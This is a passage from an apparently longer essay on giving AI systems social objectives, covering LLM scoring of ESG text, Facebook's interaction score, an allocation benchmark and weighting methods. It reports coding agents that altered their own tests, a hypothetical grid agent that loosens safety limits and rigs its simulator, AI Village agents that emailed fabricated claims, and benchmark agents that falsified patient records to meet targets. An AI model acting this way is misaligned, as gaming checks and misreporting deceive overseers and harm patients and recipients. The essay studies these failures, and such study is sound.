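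Later work has found similar patterns in language models. According to Neth, Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising against a learned model of human preferences produced the same kind of curve, with true quality rising at first and then falling. Marklund and colleagues' paper on catastrophe cites 2026 reports of coding agents that modified the tests of their own code to get better scores. These agents interfered with the measurement, which is closer to what the World Bank's managers did to China's data than to choosing the wrong trade-off between two real goods.

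Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking have been harmless and that developers can usually correct the reward. They imagine a serious case in which an AI system maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so the software still passes the tests. Recorded outages fall while the risk of a large blackout rises. A developer who spotted either trick could rule it out, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

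## When language models do the measuring and weighing

An AI system told to maximise a social index needs scores, and language models increasingly produce them. *Assessing Corporate Sustainability With Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2.9 million ESG observations that a machine learning system extracted from ten years of reports by 600 large European companies. JPMorgan reportedly plans to stop buying research and advice on shareholder votes from outside firms and to rely on its own staff and AI tools, according to *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

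Differences in measurement are the largest source of disagreement among ESG ratings, and language models could reduce them if they measured companies more consistently than human analysts do. So far, measurements seem to differ a great deal from model to model, while judgments about some of the values involved seem to vary less among models than among people. An investor who replaces six rating agencies with one model will see no disagreement, but only because they will have no second rating to compare.

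### Seven models and the same text

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven language models the same 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, in which executives of large American companies answered analysts' questions. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model scored every call on thirteen measures, such as sentiment, climate risk and integrity, using the same definitions, scales and instructions. They kept randomness to a minimum and told the models to use only the text.

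The average rank correlation between two models' orderings of the calls was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between human ESG raters. The models' task was easier in one respect because, unlike the models, the agencies choose their own attributes and indicators. It was harder in another because most of the thirteen measures stand alone, while an agency's overall rating combines many categories, which smooths out some of the noise. The comparison therefore can't show whether models or people are more consistent, but it gives little reason to expect models to end the disagreement.

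Boustanifar and Mansouri split the variation in scores into three parts:

score = overall average + call effect + model effect + remainder

Suppose one model scores two calls 0.8 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.5 and 0.3. The difference between the calls is the same in both cases, but the second model scores both calls 0.3 lower, which is a model effect. If the second model instead scores them 0.3 and 0.5, the two models rank the calls in opposite orders, and that disagreement goes into the remainder. Only the call effect is common to all the models.

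| Measure | Average rank correlation | Call effect | Model effect | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 21% | 62% | 17% |
| Climate risk | 0.58 | 59% | 10% | 31% |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 13% | 59% | 28% |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 4% | 68% | 28% |
| Average of all 13 | 0.52 | 34% | 33% | 32% |

On average, about a third of the variation in scores reflects differences between calls that all the models detect. For integrity, a company's score depends much more on which model produced it than on what the executives said.

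Some of the disagreement is about definitions. On Best Buy's November 2024 call, managers discussed the effect of import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call 0.75 for political risk and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's model, Qwen, also mentioned the tariffs in its explanation but gave a score of 0. The models applied different definitions of political risk, much as two agencies might read the same company's pay data and disagree about what equality means.

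Qwen and Anthropic's model gave more than 99% of the calls a political risk score of exactly 0, while the other five models scored 12% to 42% of them above 0. The researchers left Qwen and Anthropic's model out of the political risk results, so the reported correlation for that measure, also 0.52, covers only the other five.

If the models disagreed because the calls were ambiguous, human readers should have disagreed about them too. Boustanifar and Mansouri found no significant link between the models' disagreement about a call and later disagreement among analysts or unusual trading in the shares. They averaged the models' disagreement over all thirteen measures, which could hide a link for one of them, but the result fits their view that much of the disagreement comes from the models.

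### The counting rule

Of the thirteen measures, the models agreed least on the specificity ratio, which is the number of specific items in a text, such as names, dates and sums of money, divided by the total number of words. This measure should have been easy, because the prompt listed the seven kinds of item to count. The models agreed more when a separate prompt asked them for an overall judgement of how specific the answers were (0.54 compared with 0.23).

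The models made errors in both parts of the calculation. The median count of specific items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. Their word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than twice it, and were almost uncorrelated between models. According to its responses, DeepSeek's model estimated the word count by dividing the number of characters by 4.5.

Substituting the true word counts raised the correlation for the ratio from 0.23 to 0.47. Ordinary software can count words perfectly, so the counting errors are easy to fix. The remaining disagreement is harder to fix because the models still differed over what to count as a specific item, and a precise definition helps only if everyone applies it in the same way.

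Each score also came with a confidence rating from the model, but these ratings didn't help identify the reliable scores. About 30% of the ratings were exactly 0.80. When only scores for which both models in a pair had confidence ratings at or above their own medians were compared, the average correlation between models fell from 0.52 to 0.48. Under stricter definitions of high confidence, it fell as low as 0.33.

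### What averaging repairs

Averaging several models helps more with rankings than with levels. Let C, M and R be the shares of variance from the call effect, the model effect and the remainder. For an average of n models, Boustanifar and Mansouri calculate:

reliability of the ranking = C / (C + R/n)

reliability of the level = C / (C + M/n + R/n)

The first formula leaves out M because a strict model is strict with every company, which doesn't change their order. For integrity, averaging seven models gives a reliability of 0.76 for the ranking but only 0.51 for the level. By these formulas, reaching the researchers' benchmark of 0.80 would take nine models for the ranking and 28 for the level. Across the thirteen measures, the seven-model average reached the benchmark on ten for the ranking and on five for the level.

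If the same models score every option and the index is a weighted sum, a strict model lowers all the totals equally and the choice stays the same. The level of the scores does matter if a fund excludes every company below 0.5, if the index multiplies its scores, as the Human Development Index does, or if a rater switches models partway through and compares new scores with old ones. Refinitiv's change of method showed this last problem in human-built ratings.

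### Newer models and ESG text

Boustanifar and Mansouri used inexpensive models available in November 2025, since scoring so many calls takes hundreds of thousands of queries. They then rescored 250 of the calls on three measures with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. Agreement between the two companies' models rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment, from 0.68 to 0.73 for how clearly managers answered, and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio. The newer models counted both items and words more accurately, so their specificity ratios probably became more accurate as well as more alike. Disagreement shrank but did not disappear, although two developers and three measures are a small sample. All the models worked without tools, and a model that could run a word-counting program would presumably have done better on the ratio.

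None of the thirteen measures is an ESG rating, but two small studies of ESG text found a similar pattern. In *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring*, Kokubu (2026) had four models grade extracts from ten Japanese companies' reports from 1 to 5 on emissions targets, progress tracking and alignment with outside standards. The average rank correlation between models was 0.71, but agreement on the grades themselves was only 0.44 on weighted kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models agreed best on outside standards, where they could look for the names of well-known frameworks. The average grade was 4.35, and kappa tends to be low when most grades are close together, so the models may have agreed better than 0.44 suggests.

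Lee and Kim (2026), in *TRAE*, gave three models an easier task, sorting 6,000 Korean sentences that experts had already labelled as environmental, social, governance or irrelevant. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, was 0.80 to 0.85 for these labels and 0.62 to 0.77 for the simpler question of whether a sentence concerned ESG at all. Deciding what a sentence is about is probably easier than deciding how well it reflects on a company. Models might therefore do more to standardise how raters sort information into categories than how they score it.

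Lee and Kim also found the models' stated confidence useful, though each model tended to be overconfident. Each model alone matched the experts about 80% of the time. When all three gave the same label, they matched the experts 87% of the time, and when all three were also at least 90% confident, 95% of the time. But in the first stage, which screened out irrelevant sentences, only about a third of sentences met that stricter test. A rater could use this test to automate the easy cases and leave people to judge the rest, where disagreement is most likely.

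### Agreement about values

Language models look much more alike when someone asks for their opinions. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave models two surveys that other researchers had designed for professional fund managers and American retail investors. Each model answered every question 100 times in the role of such an investor. (The text describes ten models, while the tables list twelve.)

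| Survey answer | Human investors | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely concerned about climate change | 49% | 100% |
| Main reason for ESG investing is that it is right | 24% | 61% |
| No specific reason for ESG investing | 48% | 0% |
| Would tolerate no loss of return to improve environmental and social performance | 33% | 0% |
| Expected yearly return on ESG shares | 5.2% | 6.6% |
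| Expected yearly return on the whole market | 7.1% | 6.8% |

The uniformity is partly an effect of the method. Li and Yu set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, so a hundred answers from one model are more like one person repeating an opinion than a hundred people giving theirs. It is fairer to compare different models. All twelve reported high concern about climate change, while twelve randomly chosen retail investors would all do so about once in 5,000 times. The agreement is striking even though several of the models come from the same developers and so aren't independent.

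The models agreed that environmental and social performance matters, but they agreed less about how much return to give up for it. Their answers to that question are the closest the survey comes to a weight. Five mostly accepted a loss of 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points a year, two accepted 0.11 to 0.5, and five mostly answered that no sacrifice was necessary.

The tilt may also be weakening. Fund managers ranked environmental and social performance last among six influences on a company's long-term value, at 5.01 on average. The models' average was 4.63, but GPT-5's was 5.23 and Claude Sonnet 4 always ranked it last. This ranking is more a forecast about profits than a value judgement, so a model could rank environmental performance low here and still favour it when making value judgements.

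Models can share attitudes and still measure differently. Li and Yu suggest that the shared attitudes arise because developers train models on similar public text, much of which stresses the urgency of climate change, and then adjust them using feedback from people with similar views. That text contains a familiar answer to a general question about climate concern. But scoring a particular earnings call requires a cut-off, such as whether talk of tariffs counts as political risk, and the shared text doesn't establish where it should be.

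Agreement of this kind can hide a dispute about weights. Suppose half the people in the funder's district would give health a weight of 0.3 and the other half 0.5. The first half would choose programme B and the second half programme A. If seven models all give health 0.6, every one of them will choose A, by 0.70 to 0.58. Splitting the models' disagreement into its sources, as Berg and colleagues did for the ESG agencies, would show no contribution from weights, even though the district is divided over them.

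Averaging more models wouldn't reveal a preference that they all share. If every model favoured companies that talk about climate, the reliability formulas would count that preference as part of C, the common signal, and the average would look more reliable because of it. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that seven models' sentiment scores had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another, but the average of those scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with an established measure based on counting positive and negative words. Word counts are an imperfect measure of sentiment too, but the models' agreement doesn't show which measure is more accurate.

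Li and Yu also looked for signs that the models' opinions influence the people who use them. They ran an AI-text detector on 32,516 reports by stock analysts from 2023 and 2024, and it flagged 105, by 59 analysts. After their first flagged report, these analysts became more optimistic about companies with high ESG scores, relative to what other analysts recommended.

The effect is small. Li and Yu estimate that with AI use, a company one point higher on MSCI's ESG score, where the average is about 4.5, gained an extra 0.08 points on a five-point scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". AI use was also associated with lower optimism overall, so only companies scoring above about 5.2 were rated higher with AI use. With LSEG's ESG scores, that threshold was just below the average.

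The evidence that these analysts used AI is also thin. Li and Yu chose the detector partly because it can keep false positives to 0.5% or less. At a 0.5% rate, it would wrongly flag about 160 reports in this sample, more than the 105 it flagged in total. The true error rate may be far lower. But 70% of the flagged reports discussed ESG, compared with 36% of the others, and that gap could also arise if the detector misclassifies standard sustainability language as machine-written. Li and Yu's result makes it plausible that AI influenced analysts, but a study that recorded when analysts started using the tools would be much more convincing.

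### Writing for machine readers

Companies began adapting their reports to machines well before language models became common. Automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). Companies that expected more of these downloads produced files that were easier for software to process.

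Companies also changed their wording. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and many investors used it in their algorithms. In a 2020 summary of the same research, Cao and colleagues report that companies with many machine readers began to avoid the listed words, but only after 2011. They found no such change for words in an older general dictionary, so the shift is hard to explain as a general move towards cheerful language. According to the abstract of the published version, the response was stronger among companies that had more to gain, such as those that needed outside financing, or that faced less risk of being sued.

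This is an example of Goodhart's law applied to a measure of tone. It creates a difficulty for regulators because publishing a method lets outsiders check it, as the new EU rules on ESG ratings are meant to do, but also lets companies adjust what they write to score better.

There is less evidence about how companies respond to language models. The filing-services company DFIN already advises companies on preparing documents for the models in *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026), and mentions that analysts may use them to analyse ESG statements. This shows that there is a market for the advice, but not that the advice works. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu predicts that companies will instead withhold more information. If investors know that a model sometimes invents information, they find it harder to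 tell when a company is withholding it.

*More Than Human* gives some reason for optimism. It examined earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and found that AI-generated language was more positive but didn't appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead used less of it. But the study concerns companies that write with AI, and a company can write for a machine reader without using AI.

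Better reading skills may not solve the problem either. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to find a disclosure from whether the disclosure affects its judgement, and warns that standard reading comprehension tests aren't designed to detect when a model fails to use what it finds. A model might find a company's safety record when asked for it and still base its rating on the chairman's letter. Kokubu makes the related point that ESG grades describe what a company wrote. Toyota's average of 5 out of 5 means that its reports contained the targets, figures and references that the grading scheme required, and the models had no way to check them against Toyota's factories.

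Companies could also find it easier to tailor their statements to a language model than to a word list, because they can test drafts on the model before publishing. Suppose a company writes ten equally truthful versions of a sustainability statement, and one model's scores for them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Publishing the highest-scoring version would raise the company's score by about 0.15 on average, with no change in its conduct. If the rater averaged seven models whose scores varied independently across the drafts, the gain would fall to about 0.06. Averaging would not reduce the gain from a phrase that raised all seven models' scores equally.

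## What AI systems have done when given social goals

When an AI system with a social goal does badly, it may have failed at the task, reported results it never achieved, or successfully raised a badly built index. The theory of flawed objectives predicts only the last of these failures. The clearest case is Facebook's ranking of posts after 2018, though people did much of the optimising. In more recent tests and trials, language models have mostly failed at the task or reported false results.

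### Facebook's interaction score

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ordered the News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the site. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the feed would favour posts that start conversations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' wellbeing, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that Facebook also had a business reason. People had been commenting and posting less, and staff feared they would eventually leave.

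The new measure was called "meaningful social interactions", and it gave points for what people did with a post. At launch a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" was worth 5, and so was a reshare with no text added. A comment of at least five words or so was worth 30, as was a reshare with that much text, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced together how the ranking used these points:

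score = closeness to the poster × Σ (points for an interaction × predicted chance of it)

A machine-learned model predicted the chances, while engineers set the points by hand. The score was therefore a composite index with declared weights, recalculated for every user and every post. Here is how it would compare two posts from equally close friends, with invented chances:

| | Family photo | Political row |
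|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (1 point) | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of an angry reaction (5 points) | 0% | 2% |
| Chance of a long comment (30 points) | 1% | 3% |
| Score | 0.50 | 1.02 |

The quarrel ranks first, and would whenever a comment counted for more than four likes. The formula doesn't distinguish a kind comment from an insult, so the problem was partly measurement, not only the weights.

Staff had little more than a month to choose the points. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also used experiments to predict how much more people would post if they received extra likes or comments. The points therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them active, which could conflict. For example, many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet no interaction earned more points than a reshare with text.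 Jenna Burrell, of the research organisation Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys did not seem to have asked about what people wrote in their posts and comments.

### How publishers and parties responded

The change did what the business needed, slowing the fall in comments and mostly improving the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

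In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best there. One, about things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But an internal Facebook study that November supported him, finding that negative comments on a BuzzFeed link led to more clicks and that the same was true of other popular publishers.

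Political parties also adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that campaigns negatively has a reason to blame an algorithm. There is little independent evidence. One outside firm found that the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period followed clashes about Catalan independence, which could also explain the rise.

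Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. The company also said it had tested several versions of the score before launch and kept refining it. Stone's point is fair, because internal memos and complaints from political parties can show that the score rewarded anger, but not how much of the anger it caused.

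### The dispute over the angry emoji

Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, before it introduced the new score. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that staff suspected early on that this could favour spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. Some staff wanted to give angry reactions less weight, and one wanted to remove the button. Others defended anger as a basic human emotion, or pointed out that protest movements against corrupt regimes might depend on posts that provoke it. User data could not have settled this dispute, because it was about values.

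Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 4 in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. That September, it set the "angry" reaction's weight to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Staff had considered 0 and 0.5 for anger, and had asked the communications team which would be more "externally defendable".

After Facebook cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not fall. If that is right, Facebook had been operating inside its Pareto frontier, meaning it could have improved the feed without losing anything it cared about. The effect of the cut is hard to isolate, because the company changed other weights at about the same time.

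The angry emoji probably also gets too much of the blame. Reason (2021) points out that "love" had the same extra weight and that people used it far more often, 11 billion times a week compared with 429 million for anger. They clicked "like" 63 billion times a week. With love and anger at five points each, anger would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three reactions. In the invented example, cutting anger's weight to zero only lowers the row's score from 1.02 to 0.92. The weight on comments seems more important, and it stayed high in 2020, when Facebook cut reshares to 1.5 points. Narayanan suspects that this fix also backfired, by further favouring posts that provoke comments, but there are too few later documents to check.

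Other flaws had nothing to do with values. Until 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, but it earned the same points there as anywhere else. When Facebook judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score. The average score was a few hundred, but a few posts scored as high as a billion and could still reach the top of the feed after their scores were halved.

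In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. In early tests on civic and health posts, removing the boost had reduced the spread of false content. Stepanov wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if it materially reduced the interaction score. Facebook had introduced the score to improve wellbeing, but a drop in it was now grounds for rejecting a change meant to protect wellbeing.

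In early 2021 Facebook tried a more direct measure, training models on user surveys to label posts "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable posts but also made people open the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one.

### Twenty models sharing out work

Facebook's system applied weights that its engineers had chosen. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models strike the balance themselves. Each of 20 models assigned jobs, which were mathematics problems and factual questions, to 12 smaller language models over about 100 rounds, in 63 different cases. In the test, a job counts as a benefit to its recipient, and a correct answer counts as a benefit to the whole community. Some recipients were much better at the jobs than others, so the allocator had to choose between output and equality.

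Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depends on how long the answers are. Fairness is based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same number of jobs and close to 1 when one recipient gets them all:

combined score = (1 − Gini) × efficiency

If six of the 12 recipients share all the jobs equally and the rest get none, fairness is 0.5. The researchers also ran some simple rules for comparison:

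| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest jobs | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the best performers so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (top model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (fifth) | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Rule: pick at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (last) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

All 20 models were less fair and more efficient than random choice. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of them have a strong utilitarian preference. That label is imprecise, because the models favoured output, whereas a utilitarian who counted jobs as welfare would add up the jobs and be indifferent to who got them.

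The models were not very good at achieving efficiency, however. The best model reached an efficiency of 69, while the simple rule reached 122. By the published figures, 15 of the 20 models did worse on both fairness and efficiency than at least one other model. GPT-5-High, for example, was less fair and less efficient than Claude Sonnet 4. No weighting of the two measures could rank these 15 models first, so their results look more like incompetence than a preference for efficiency.

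Shi and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Each recipient started with a public rating of its general ability, and the weaker allocators tended to keep relying on these ratings instead of looking at who was answering correctly. The test may also have made the job harder than necessary, because the models could see only the last three turns, whereas the rule that favoured the best performers used each recipient's running record.

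The combined score is a composite index, and people could reasonably choose another. The researchers multiplied efficiency by fairness so that an allocator couldn't score well by completely sacrificing one for the other. Yet the rule designed for efficiency outscored every model with a fairness of 0.25, and random choice outscored 15 of the models.

A model's rank also depends on whether its fairness and efficiency scores are multiplied before or after averaging. Multiplying the published averages would put Claude Sonnet 4 first among the models, with 33.8, ahead of DeepSeek-V3-0324 with 32.0. Claude Sonnet 4 is fifth on the leaderboard, presumably because the leaderboard scores were multiplied within each case and then averaged. Both procedures are defensible, and the models' behaviour is the same under either.

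The models' balance between output and equality also changed with their instructions. Shi and colleagues told ten of the models they would be penalised for high inequality, which raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by about 6 points. When they limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. A buyer therefore could not check a model's implicit weights once and assume they would stay the same.

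*Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares language models' judgements with people's on whether a division of goods is fair. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026), a model writes the rule that turns residents' votes on public projects into spending, rather than picking the projects itself. Where residents ticked the projects they approved of, the model's rules produced more total welfare than existing rules designed for proportional representation, with about the same fairness. The rules also worked well on larger votes than the ones used to develop them. People can read such a rule before they adopt it. The model succeeded at an explicit social objective, though that success is judged by the paper's own measures of welfare and fairness.

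### Reducing poverty without an index

AI Village is a long-running project in which language models work as agents. Each has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. The project's organisers at AI Digest set the agents a new goal every few weeks. In late October 2025 the goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible, with no formula or definition of progress.

AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a log summarised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that may contain errors, describes how the agents built a benefits screener, a website that tells people which government programmes they may qualify for. One version worked and covered six countries. The agents planned to advertise it on Reddit, but Reddit blocked them. They then emailed more than 50 organisations and spent the final day failing to fix an indentation error in one file. Nobody used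 the screener. Any index of people helped would have been about zero whatever its weights, so this was a failure of competence.

Over two weeks, Claude agents also tried to send about 300 emails, some promoting the screener to charities and others promoting a puzzle game to journalists. Tekofsky read the emails for *What Do We Tell the Humans?* and found that most contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

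Some of the claims grew out of real replies from the charity Heifer International, which turned the screener down in separate messages to two of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Within tens of emails, agents were writing that Heifer had adopted the screener or was deploying it around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 had recorded both the rejection and the supposed validation in its memory, apparently without noticing that they conflicted. The agents also made up teacher testimonials and player numbers for the puzzle game. They fabricated as readily for the game as for poverty relief, so the social goal seems neither to have caused the behaviour nor to have restrained it.

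GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar made-up claims, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. Tekofsky found no sign in the Claude agents' reasoning that they intended to deceive anyone. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the organisers then searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning from across the project and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did. This counts only stated intentions, so it doesn't show how many of the other false claims were deliberate. Whether a false claim was deliberate hardly matters to a charity that receives it. The organisers have since told agents not to send unsolicited messages.

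The Village has also run two charity drives, whose results could be measured in money raised. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that four agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for Malaria Consortium in 2025. In 2026 a more capable group raised $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) gives several reasons for the fall that are unrelated to ability. Most of the 2025 donors were people following the project, but by 2026 fewer people followed it and the novelty had worn off. Humans could also join the agents' chat and help them in 2025, but not in 2026.

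The agents also aimed most of their promotion in 2026 at other AI agents. On one blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. This was poor judgement, and that year's lower total may partly reflect such mistakes. But a ranking by money raised would put the weaker models of 2025 well ahead, much as a project can score well on a social return ratio because of circumstances it didn't create. Neither total shows how much the donors would have given to charity anyway.

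The organisers call the Village's results existence proofs, which show what agents can do but not how often they do it. The Village runs one copy of each model, with a single memory, and agents pick up one another's mistakes. Tekofsky also reports that agents from late 2025 fabricated less and stayed on task longer than those from earlier in the year. The project is still not a controlled experiment, though it has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

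### Falsified records under pressure

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests false reporting more systematically. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in healthcare. Each gives an agent a role, some rules, a task and a target. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day to keep the trial from being cancelled. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file are eligible, so an honest agent will miss the target, but the agent can edit the patients' records. One model decided, with no evidence, that the other 25 patients' test results were probably data entry errors, and changed them so that all 25 qualified.

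A 2026 revision of the paper covers 12 models, each with up to 80 runs. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 63% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for nine of the 12 models. A panel of other language models judged the runs. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.81 for this panel, compared with 0.55 for the six ESG agencies. However, no people checked the verdicts, and models that agree can share the same mistake.

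The researchers wrote two versions of every scenario. One instructs the agent to make sure it reaches the target, and the other only mentions that success depends on reaching it. Across all the models, the agents broke the rules in about 34% of runs with the instruction and 29% without it. Most of the violations therefore didn't depend on a direct order, so telling an agent which number matters may lead to almost as many violations as ordering it to reach a target.

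Ignorance of the rules explains little of this. When the researchers later asked each model to judge its own runs, the models identified 83% of their 298 violations as unethical. A model that recognises a violation afterwards may not have noticed it at the time, but the result suggests that better knowledge of ethics would not be enough to prevent such violations.

One could describe this as giving the target too much weight and the rules too little. It still differs from what happened at Facebook, because people there really did write more comments, while the number of eligible patients in the clinical trial never changed. An agent that keeps the records behind a social index could raise the index in the same way, as prosecutors allege staff at a carbon developer did with their stove surveys.

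Newer models were not reliably better. Li and colleagues compared nine of the models with their predecessors and found lower violation rates in five families and higher rates in four, although only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance. They don't present the rates as estimates for ordinary use, since they invented the scenarios and deliberately left loopholes in some of them. The rates also depend heavily on the setting. Agents in two scenarios had almost the same job of checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and writing a report. Violations occurred in 67% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, compared with 4.5% when it was for renewing a government research grant.

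## Ways to set a social objective when the weights are disputed

Many choices depend on weights that people dispute, although better weights would not have stopped an agent from editing patients' records. In the funder's district, half the people would give health a weight of 0.3 and choose programme B, while the other half would give it 0.5 and choose programme A. A designer who must give an AI system an objective for this district may not be able to wait for them to agree.

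### Acting only where the weights agree

The system could act on a comparison only when the result is the same at every admissible weight, as in Foster and colleagues' test of robust rankings, and otherwise refer the choice to people. If the weights range from 0.3 to 0.5, it can reject the programme that loses to both A and B at every weight. It can also reject the compromise programme, which scores 0.6 on health and 0.55 on income, because B beats it throughout this range. It can't choose between A and B, because B leads by 0.09 at one end of the range and A leads by 0.05 at the other.

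The funder now has two candidates instead of four, and can choose between them by deciding whether one more percentage point of vaccination is worth 75 cents a month per household. The drawback is that people will have to answer many such questions, because close comparisons, like those among the top countries in the HDI, often depend on the weights. Neither programme helps anyone while the funder waits for an answer.

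*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) lists other things a system could do when it can't rank two options. It could do nothing, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or treat the two as equally good. Eckersley considers none of these ideal, and treating the options as equal can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose the funder already pays for B, and someone proposes switching to A. Which is better depends on the weights, so the system allows the switch. Someone then proposes switching from A to the compromise. The ranking again depends on the weights, because the compromise beats A when health has a weight below a third, so the system allows this switch too. The funder now has a programme that is worse than B at every admissible weight. To prevent this, the system has to keep a record of the options it gave up and refuse any option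 that is worse than one of them at every admissible weight.

If nobody is available to decide, the system could choose the programme with the smaller worst-case shortfall. For weights from 0.3 to 0.5 that is B, which can fall short by at most 0.05, but for weights from 0.35 to 0.55 it is A. Whoever sets the range of weights therefore has some control over the result.

A designer can extend the rule to rival measurements by acting only when all the assessors agree. However, few options may pass this test, as Lohmann and colleagues found with six ESG raters.

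### Adding up people's preferences

A designer could instead ask people what they want and combine their answers by a published rule. AI developers already combine people's judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns a score that predicts their choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under ideal conditions, these scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

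The Borda count depends on which alternatives are present. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, so A scores 55% and B scores 45%. Now add a copy of B that everyone ranks just below the original. A still scores 55% against each rival, but B scores 45% against A and 100% against its copy, so B's average rises to 72.5% and it ranks first. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models easily produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of versions in the training data can affect what a model learns to prefer.

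Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a more open method. They estimate each person's weights from that person's own choices, then summarise a system's behaviour by its impact on each attribute:

impact = average over decisions of (first option − second option) × (chance of choosing the first − ½)

person's welfare = Σ (person's weight on an attribute × impact on that attribute)

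A system that tosses a coin for every decision has an impact of zero, so anyone with negative welfare would have been better off with coin tosses. Because welfare is a weighted sum of impacts, a designer can maximise average welfare while requiring that nobody's welfare fall below a set minimum, and a computer can solve this problem exactly.

In the district, suppose the only decision is between A and B. B scores 0.4 lower on health and 0.3 higher on income, which gives these results:

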